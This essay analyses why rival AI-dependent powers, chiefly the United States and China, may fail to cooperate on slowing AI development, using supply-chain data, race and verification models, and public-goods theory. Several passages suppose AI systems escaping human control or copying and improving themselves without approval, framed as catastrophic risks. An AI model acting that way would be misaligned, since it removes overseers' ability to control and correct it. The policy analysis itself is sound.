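# Why rival powers that depend on AI may fail to cooperate: free-riding, verification and the incentive to defect

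## What the rival powers depend on, and why that might push them to cooperate

An AI-dependent power is a state whose economy, government or armed forces rely on AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. The two largest, the United States and China, are rivals. They also face a common danger, since an AI system that escapes human control in one country could harm the other, and each needs goods that the other or its partners produce. Shared danger, mutual dependence and mutual vulnerability create structural pressure, a push towards cooperation that comes from the situation itself. Many writers expect this pressure to bring about agreement whatever the leaders think of each other. But two states can both be under such pressure, both prefer an agreement to none, and still fail to make or keep one.

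### Who controls each layer

How much pressure rival powers face to cooperate depends on who needs what from whom, and this changes several times along the supply chain from the mine to the finished AI model.

The supply chain starts with minerals. Manufacturers use rare earths, a group of metals, mainly in strong magnets for motors and weapons, and they use gallium and germanium in semiconductors. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91% of them, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. New American projects and higher Malaysian output cut China's refining share to 85% in 2025, and the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) projects 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule. Rare earths are an extreme case, but China is the leading refiner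 of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to Electric Energy Online (2026), a trade site drawing on IEA data.

The United States and its allies dominate the supply of chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment in a chip factory. Export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, prints about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips.

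Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI chips, though estimates of its share vary with what is counted. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, credits it with more than 85% of the market. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about three-fifths of AI computing power, and Duprey (2026), in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*, at nearly two-thirds of what the industry shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The lower figures probably include chips that Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres, which barely show up in sales figures. These designers are all American, but the factories are not. Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its processors, and South Korean companies are major suppliers of the fast memory that sits beside them.

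China's leading chip designer, Huawei, has relied on the same suppliers. A teardown of its best 2025 chip found Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also weaker, so together they would provide less than 4% as much compute, the computing power developers use to train and run AI models, as Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028.

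China, however, has the advantage in electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about a third of world output and 2.4 times the American total, as Yew and Wen report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026). American developers wait years for grid connections and transmission lines. The United States does not make enough transformers for its own grid and imports some from China.

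Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). All of Europe's major publicly reported sites together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon–Anthropic site in Indiana. For China, the best evidence comes from satellite images. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the cooling units at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips would fill them. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip used as a common unit), with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI estimates in *Colossus 2* that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's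 largest site by computing capacity, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million. Horinger, one of the largest sites in China, therefore has about 7% as much. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, and no single state controls them all. American, French, Japanese and Chinese companies lay the cables, which come ashore in well over a hundred countries.

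Cloud services, through which customers rent computing power over those cables, are far more concentrated. Four American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) hold over 70% of the global market, by Fishman's figures. Chinese companies are customers too. They owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented capacity at about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies also owned roughly 1 million H100s' worth of chips, so renting would about double the computing power they can use.

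Dan Wang estimated in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026 that American laboratories' AI models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is small compared with the gap in chips.

Not all of this dependence gives anyone leverage. A chokepoint is a good or service so concentrated in one state's hands that the state can deny it to others, who have no quick substitute. Fishman adds that the state must be able to hurt the target badly without much harm to itself. Medical masks were not a chokepoint, because they could be replaced quickly. The United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, but within a year of the outbreak American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Refined rare earths have no quick substitute, because a mine typically takes nine years to reach production, and Nvidia's chips have none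 either. China's electricity surplus is not a chokepoint, because China can use it to build data centres but cannot withhold it from the United States.

### Three reasons to expect cooperation

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, set out the argument that shared catastrophic risk gives rivals a reason to cooperate. AI systems built in one state may do harm in another, and rivals have reason to work together on dangers that no state can manage alone. A state may even help its rival out of self-interest. They recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without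 revealing weapons secrets. A technique that reliably stopped AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval might likewise be worth sharing with a rival.

The condition about secrets matters because joint safety work can expose sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the reasons rivals hesitate, along with the risk that such work can make AI systems more capable or help the side that is behind to catch up. A shared danger gives both states a motive to cooperate, but each still has to find a form of cooperation whose risks it can accept.

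Norman Angell argued before the First World War that states with such entangled trade and credit could no longer profit from conquering one another. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay against American chip controls, makes a similar argument about AI. It puts the controls' cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, adds the cost of Chinese retaliation in minerals, and concludes that the race has many losers and no winner. The costs now fall on both sides because, as the political scientist Farrell points out in *The Weaponized World Economy*, Washington has spent two decades using chokepoints against others and now faces powers that have chokepoints too.

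But a large total cost restrains a state only if that state bears enough of it. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30% of the American supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the US economy more than $600 billion. If those numbers are even roughly right, China has a reason to threaten to cut off supply, and the United States has a reason to end its dependence rather than to cooperate. Fishman finds both governments gathering leverage and building defences at the same time.

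In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known argument that vulnerable infrastructure can restrain rival powers. In their view, a state that bids for dominance through AI has reason to hold back because it must expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by striking data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The targets are few and expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2 data centre alone represents $35.8 billion of capital, and a ship dragging its anchor can cut an undersea cable.

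The Cairo Review essay warns that the same vulnerability could have the opposite result. If neither government knows how close the other is to a decisive lead, either might attack the other's data centres first, and Beijing might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips. This is hard to rule out. The threat of sabotage deters only if each side can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary development and believes it won't be attacked if it holds back.

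### The choice as a game

Game theory puts these arguments in a common form. Suppose two powers each choose between racing (developing AI as fast as possible) and pacing (holding development to a speed that safety work can match). The numbers are invented and represent how much each power values each outcome.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 each | 3 each |
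| One races, the other paces | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China paces, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and China faces the same numbers, so both race and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because even a power certain of its rival's restraint would gain from defecting, which means breaking an agreement or declining to show restraint while others show it.

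If the reward for racing alone falls from 5 to 2, the United States does better by pacing when China paces, since it gets 3 instead of 2. If China races, racing is still the better reply. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each desert to chase a hare. It has two stable outcomes, mutual pacing and mutual racing, and which one results depends on what each power expects the other to do. If a power thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pacing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. If the reward for racing alone rises to 2.5, the power needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will pace. At 3 or above, pacing is never the better choice, however sure the power is.

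In these terms, the three arguments for structural pressure are claims that racing alone is worth less than 5. A lone racer gets less if it loses its supply of chips or rare earths, or if its data centres are sabotaged. Shared catastrophic risk also lowers the value of racing alone, but it makes pacing alone worse too. Suppose that any racing, by one power or both, brings a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves each with a payoff of −10, and that otherwise the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma apply. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual pacing. But pacing alone falls to −2, because the catastrophe also hits the power that paced, while mutual racing is worth −1.2. A power that expects its rival to race will therefore race as well, even though both options leave it with a loss. Danger on this scale makes an agreement stable once both sides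 trust it, but doesn't by itself create that trust.

Five barriers can still keep the powers racing. Each state is tempted to free-ride, enjoying the safety that others' restraint provides without doing its share. Verification, which means checking by inspection, instruments or intelligence that a party is keeping its agreement, may be too weak to catch a breach in time. A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but both know that one of them will later gain by breaking it. When vulnerability is unequal, the side that a break would hurt less has little reason to make concessions. And a state that builds its economy around a partner's chips, minerals or cloud services gives that partner an opportunity to exploit the dependence.

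## Models of two rivals: when racing pays better than restraint

Whether two powers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what each would gain by racing while the other holds back. Economists and philosophers have built models that derive this gain from assumptions about how fast the rivals can move, how dangerous speed is, and how soon each notices what the other is doing. In some of these models the rivals race to disaster, while in others self-interest stops them.

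### Cutting corners to finish first

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) that a journal published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful winner gets 1, a disaster leaves everyone with 0, and a team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

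Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, and a win is worth *s*, so it gains ε*s*. But it already had an even chance of winning, and that win is now ε more likely to end in disaster, so it loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* is one half. Both teams settle there, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

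If each team learns its own capability, or if both teams learn both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67%. A leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Less hostility lowers the risk. With *e* at one half, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both teams know both.

This finding, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous, concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, though it is sometimes used to argue against openness between rivals. Verification provides knowledge of how a rival is behaving, which has no role in this model because each team chooses once and can't respond to what the other does. The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy (both are worth 0 when *e* is 1), which is strange if the disaster might be human extinction.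 Later models drop one or the other of these assumptions.

### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each watch and respond to the other. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits arrives at a rate λ, which is constant in the simplest case but can rise with distance above the threshold in the full model. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit is e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its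 own capability and *B* its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4, and one more unit for its rival divides it by about 2.7. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

When both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. When both pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth but exposes the firms to disaster at rate λ. If λ is smaller than this gain, both firms earn more by racing, so they face no dilemma. Only racing is stable, and no promise to pace will last.

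The other cutoff comes from the case of a firm that is slightly ahead, is at the threshold and faces a rival that will never slow down. If the firm slows to *g*, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and avoids the disaster rate λ for as long as it stays ahead. When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, it slows down whatever its rival does, so pacing is the only stable outcome. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.

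With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If a racing firm gains one unit of capability per time unit, these rates mean a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster for each time unit spent above the threshold. These risks are very high because the example makes capability enormously profitable and because a firm in this model loses only its profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted the harm to everyone else. A government would presumably count at least the harm to its own citizens.

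If λ is 0.9, between the cutoffs, and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r* = 3, pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5, or 0.40 times a firm's starting profit. Racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/2.9, or about 0.34 times. Both firms would gain about 16% if both paced instead of racing, but a firm convinced that its rival will race does best to race too.

Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on when it starts. Once both firms are above the threshold, they remain in danger during a pause until safety catches up. With these numbers, the payoff formulas imply that the wait stops being worthwhile when the firms are 0.06 units above the threshold, which they reach after racing for about an eighth of a time unit. Two rivals could therefore both prefer an agreement today and both reject the same agreement slightly later, even if their trust and their views about risk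 have not changed.

I'd expect most objections to fall on *g*, since the model has safety advancing at the same speed whether the firms race or pause.

 

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give reasons why slowing AI development could either hinder or help safety research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) Safety researchers need advanced systems to study and may soon use them as assistants, so pausing capability development could slow their work too. But if racing doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Competition also draws staff and computing power away from safety. If access to advanced systems matters more, pausing improves safety less than Fudenberg and Koh assume, but if the lost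 time and resources matter more, racing does more harm than they assume.

### How soon a breach must come to light

So far, each firm has seen its rival's every move immediately. In practice, a company can develop a model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a detection lag *L*, the time between a breach and its discovery. A firm deploys a new model *L* after building it. Until then, the model earns nothing, endangers nobody, and is hidden from the rival.

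Suppose a firm breaks a pacing agreement and races in secret, and its rival starts racing on discovering this. Until then the cheat's profits grow at α − β*g* = 1.5. Set against discounting at 3 and a disaster rate of 0.9, that makes their value shrink at a net rate of 2.4. After discovery they grow at only 1, and the net rate is 2.9. The cheat keeps the lead it built up, however, because both firms have the same top speed. Adding the two periods gives the value of cheating:

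B(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9

If the rival discovers the cheating instantly, cheating returns 0.34, well below the 0.40 from pacing. The return reaches 0.40 if discovery takes about 0.61 time units. By then the cheat is 0.3 units ahead, and its profit is about 36% higher than it would be if its rival were level. If discovery takes any longer, cheating returns more than pacing, so pacing collapses.

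The same formula gives the longest tolerable lag for other levels of danger.

| Disaster rate λ | Chance of disaster per time unit above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | Pacing never survives |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 61% | 0.87 |
| 1.2 | 70% | Any lag |

Inspection fast enough to deter one state may therefore be far too slow to deter another. A state that puts λ at 0.6 will cheat unless its rival would detect cheating about seven times sooner than is needed to deter a state that puts λ at 0.9. An agreement between them has to meet the shorter deadline, which is that of the state less worried about AI. Even fast detection doesn't guarantee restraint. With any lag, mutual racing remains a possible outcome at every level of danger, because a firm that expects its rival to race may still do best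 by racing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same economists, looks at trust. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows the other is rational, the race always ends, and it goes no further than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever becomes stable and disaster is certain.

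Now suppose each firm also fears that its rival is the kind that will never stop. The firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. If each firm can learn sooner that its rival has stopped, stopping first is safer, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But a firm then also loses little by waiting, so it is tempted to race past the agreed date until it sees that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

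In the worked example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Stopping together can hold if news takes more than 2.3 time units to arrive on average. Between 0.56 and 2.3 units, neither firm ever stops. Below 0.56, it becomes worthwhile to stop first. A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore undo an agreement that poor monitoring would have allowed. But with these numbers, the effect appears only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never hurts.

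*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which verification of AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break out and win, less stable.

### When one side is ahead

Most of these results assume that the rivals start out equal. The United States and China don't, and models differ on whether the stronger or the weaker power is the obstacle to restraint.

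In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it is the leader. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with the same growth rates and overall danger as before, in which a firm on the safety threshold leads by 0.1 units. It can pace while its rival catches up, which takes 0.2 time units. If the rival then paces too, the leader's payoff is 0.370, compared with 0.345 from racing at once. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, the leader's payoff is 0.340. The leader would gain about 7% if its rival reciprocates and lose about 1.5% if it doesn't, so a short trial of restraint is a good bet even for a fairly suspicious leader. But a larger lead is more valuable to keep. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9, the payoff formulas imply that a firm more than 0.29 units ahead will race forever rather than let its rival draw level.

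Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the opposite. They model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A win by a pausing state is safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it does, both states face a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, *C*, can be many times larger. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing without a catastrophe is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The leader's chance of winning depends on its lead and on how uncertain everyone is about what superintelligence requires.

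These assumptions produce four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, either both pause regardless of what the other does, or the leader pauses regardless and the laggard follows. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty.

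| Cost of catastrophe *C* | Rivals level | One rival ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 1.6 to 3.9 | Trust | Subversion |
| 3.9 to 8.9 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Above 8.9 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Subversion arises because the laggard has little to lose by racing. With a gap of 0.3, it has a 5% chance of winning if both states pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 18%. At *C* = 2, racing is worth 0.18 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.10, which is twice the 0.05 it expects from pausing. The leader still wins 82% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races, so it has little reason to take risks.

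The two models reach different conclusions because they reward progress differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the whole prize goes to whoever finishes first, so a leader that is likely to win can proceed carefully. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every advance earns money, so a leader that slows down loses income immediately. The laggard also does no harm by catching up in their model, since only the most advanced system is dangerous. An agreement has to offer the leading state a reason to slow down if AI mostly brings steady commercial and military gains, but it has to win over the state that is behind if AI promises one decisive victory.

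Roussel and colleagues list several limits of their model. The states choose only once, both know the size of the gap, both consider catastrophe equally bad, and the race ends when one succeeds. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. But readers can easily check the formulas and try other values in them.

### What winning is worth

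The size of the winner's prize explains much of why some models predict a race and others a pause. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy, even given existential risk. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the choice to speed up AGI as a trade-off between a first-mover advantage and dangers such as loss of control and war between great powers. Its report suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. In Roussel and colleagues' model, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the harm a catastrophe must cause for rivals to be able to sustain a mutual pause, from 1.6 to 0.8.

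Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much racing is worth. They start with its supporters' view, a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, mutual restraint gives each state 3, and mutual racing gives each 2. They then argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. Even if AI behaves well, there are still risks of misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control. AI might also locate an enemy's nuclear submarines, which could tempt a state to strike first. And laws and institutions can't adapt as fast as a race moves. For these reasons they cut the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1.

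That change isn't enough, because racing is still the better reply to either choice (4 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). Their argument holds only if the lone racer's 4 falls below 3, and they support this by doubting that racing would win a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. The lead needed may be very large, and several things would keep a racer's actual lead small. Copying a frontier system is easier than building one, and AI companies can't currently stop the most capable states from stealing their models. A state that saw its rival about to win could also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

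The strongest reply is that AI systems which improve AI could turn a small lead into a large one before anyone has time to copy or steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open both whether this would happen and whether a state that is certain its rival will race should race too. But they reject the assumption of certainty, because a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race.

A smaller prize may not end a race that has begun. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm just as hard if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in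 and hope to win. The same interdependence means that if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A state that could bind itself like this might start a slowdown without waiting for a treaty, provided its rival believed it.

### What danger does to the incentive

In most of these models, more danger means more restraint, but how much more depends on numbers that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues derive their 15% from surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. If a racing victory carried a 5% risk instead, their formulas would raise the cost at which evenly matched rivals can sustain a pause from 1.6 to 2.9. This cutoff rises by less than the fall in risk alone would suggest, because in their model a racer that takes a smaller risk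 also gains less speed. Doubling the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible lowers the cutoff to about 0.8, because cutting corners then gives a racer a smaller chance of winning.

Growing alarm about AI will make a moratorium easier, as Roussel and colleagues expect, only if stopping makes the world safer. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* in which the danger remains after development stops, as it might if existing systems could cause a disaster at any time. In this version, the deterrent to going further is the resulting increase in the disaster rate, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing disaster rate. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and one more step adds 0.1 to the disaster rate. The deterrent is 0.5 (0.1/0.2) if the existing disaster rate is 0.1, but only 0.1 (0.1/1.0) if it is 0.9. A general rise in danger therefore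 prolongs the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have little future left to protect.

Whether a government has reason to stop therefore depends on which systems it fears. A government that fears the next generation of systems has a reason to stop before building it. If it believes existing systems have already made disaster likely, it may see little point in stopping, unless safety work during the pause can reduce that danger.

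### Sharing technology, safety or the prize

If inequality makes restraint harder, the leader could offer the laggard technology in return for holding back. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technologies and discoveries, or merging into joint projects, to reduce enmity, which always lowers the risk in their model. The results of later models are more mixed.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader can give away enough technology to close a gap of 0.3. If catastrophe would be 1.6 to 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, the transfer changes the game from Subversion, in which the laggard races, to Trust, in which both states may pause. Between 3.9 and 8.9, the transfer does harm, because both states would have paused without it and now each has to worry about whether the other will. Below 1.6, the transfer leads both states to race where only one would have otherwise. The leader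 would need a good idea of how bad its rival considers catastrophe before it could predict which effect the transfer would have.

A leader that hands over its knowledge also loses its advantage immediately. With the numbers used earlier for *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, including a disaster rate of 0.9, handing over everything at once and then pacing together beats racing only if the lead is below about 0.15 units. Pacing while the rival catches up by its own efforts beats racing for leads of up to 0.29, because the leader keeps earning more than its rival in the meantime. The leader also can't take knowledge back, and a laggard is in a much better position to break the agreement once it has drawn level.

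Sharing safety techniques avoids some of this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with safety then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. At a disaster rate of 0.9, racing and pacing were both stable before the change, and now only pacing is stable. The leader doesn't have to give up its lead to get this result. But as Bucknall and colleagues noted, safety work can reveal secrets or make systems more capable, and sharing it would then give away part of that lead.

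Rivals could also agree in advance to a windfall clause, which commits whoever wins to share part of the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that, before a clear leader has emerged, such a clause can in theory guarantee full safety while raising every firm's expected payoff, and that firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the clause lowers *W*. With a gap of 0.3, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which the laggard will pause from 3.9 to about 2.5, and the leader still pauses. In principle this is better than giving away technology, because it restrains the laggard without making it a stronger competitor. But the laggard has to give up its chance of winning now in return for a later payment, which the winner may by then be powerful enough to refuse.

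## Models of many powers: free-riding on restraint and enforcement

Most of the models above have two players, and each knows that its own choice matters. With more players, a power can hope that the others will hold back even if it does not. Economists study this temptation to free-ride through the theory of public goods.

One person's use of a public good leaves no less for anyone else, and its suppliers can't keep anyone from using it. The economist Scott Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of a darker night sky, which improves the view of a meteor shower for everyone, including people who leave their own lights on. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is also a public good. If the United States delays a dangerous system, Brazil is safer too, even if it does nothing in return.

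Safety research fits the definition of a public good less well. Published findings are a public good, as *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out, but the chips, money and specialists used to produce them are not, and a state can keep a technique secret for a time.

Within a country, the government pays for public goods such as defence by taxing everyone. There is no world government to tax states, so they have to supply global public goods voluntarily.

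### Five powers and a treaty

Suppose five powers each decide whether to restrain their AI development. A power that restrains loses 3 but adds 1 in safety for every power, including itself. If all five restrain, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. If only four restrain, the fifth gets 4 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, a power is 2 worse off if it restrains, so each has reason not to. If none restrain, each gets 0.

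The temptation grows as more powers share the same total benefit. If 50 powers share a benefit of 5, each gets only 0.1 from its own restraint.

Powers can benefit from restraint without everyone taking part. Four restrained powers would each gain 1 even if the fifth did nothing. But such a subgroup has its own collective action problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*.

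A treaty might deter free-riding with a threat that all members will abandon restraint if any one leaves. Suppose all five powers sign and one then leaves. The threat isn't credible, because the other four get 1 each if they continue to restrain themselves and 0 if they stop. They therefore continue, and the deserter gets 4. In a treaty of four, the same threat can work. If one power leaves, the remaining three get 0 whether they continue or stop, so they lose nothing by carrying out the threat. If they do, the deserter gets 0 instead of the 1 it had as a member. Four powers can therefore keep one another in the treaty while the fifth benefits from their restraint without restraining itself.

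Barrett finds the same pattern in treaties generally. As membership grows, members lose more by carrying out a threat, so the threat becomes less credible. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, other countries implemented it anyway. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, he concludes that the number of countries that can cooperate depends on the problem, with three being too many for some problems and 200 being few for others. He also concludes that a treaty of about 200 countries can enforce itself only when the gains from cooperation are small.

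Suppose there are twenty powers, and each act of restraint still yields 1 to everyone. A treaty of all twenty is safe from desertion only if, after one power left, the other nineteen would be no worse off if they stopped too. That requires each power to give up at least 19 by restraining itself, so full cooperation gains each power at most 1. If restraint means giving up only 3, full cooperation gains each power 17, but the treaty doesn't hold, because the other nineteen would still be better off continuing after one left.

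### When one power will pay alone

A public good can be supplied despite free-riding. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. In the example, each act of restraint produces a total benefit of 5. If one power receives 70% of this, it gains 3.5 from its own restraint and gives up 3, so it restrains itself whatever the others do.

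The other four powers, all small, share the remaining 1.5, or 0.375 each, and have no reason to follow. Even if all five restrained themselves, each small power would give up 3 and get back less than 2. But the large power gains 3.5 whenever another power restrains itself, so it could pay a small power 2.7 to join and both would be better off.

Rich countries did something similar to protect the ozone layer, whose loss threatened them most. Under the 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol, they compensated developing countries for the extra costs of complying, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Barrett counts the protocol among the greatest successes in supplying global public goods.

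Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might form a privileged group for AI safety by enforcing standards that serve their own interests and also protect everyone else. This seems more plausible for testing or research than for a pause, because a pause is expensive and no single state would receive most of the benefit of avoiding a global catastrophe.

A state may wait for others to pay even when it would gain enough to justify paying itself. Eradicating smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year in 1967 dollars, more than the $98 million the campaign received in international aid in total. Barrett reports that voluntary contributions were still meager and that the campaign nearly failed.

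### The sum of efforts, the weakest or the best

In the five-power example, each act of restraint adds the same amount of safety. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) points out that some public goods depend instead on the smallest or largest contribution. The table keeps the cost at 3 and changes only how the contributions combine.

| What the good depends on | Benefit to each power | Example from Barrett | When a power gains by paying |
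|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 1 for every power that pays | Cutting greenhouse gases | Never |
| Weakest effort | 5 if all pay, otherwise 0 | Eradicating a disease | Only if all the others pay |
| Single best effort | 5 if anyone pays | Discovering a vaccine | Only if nobody else pays |

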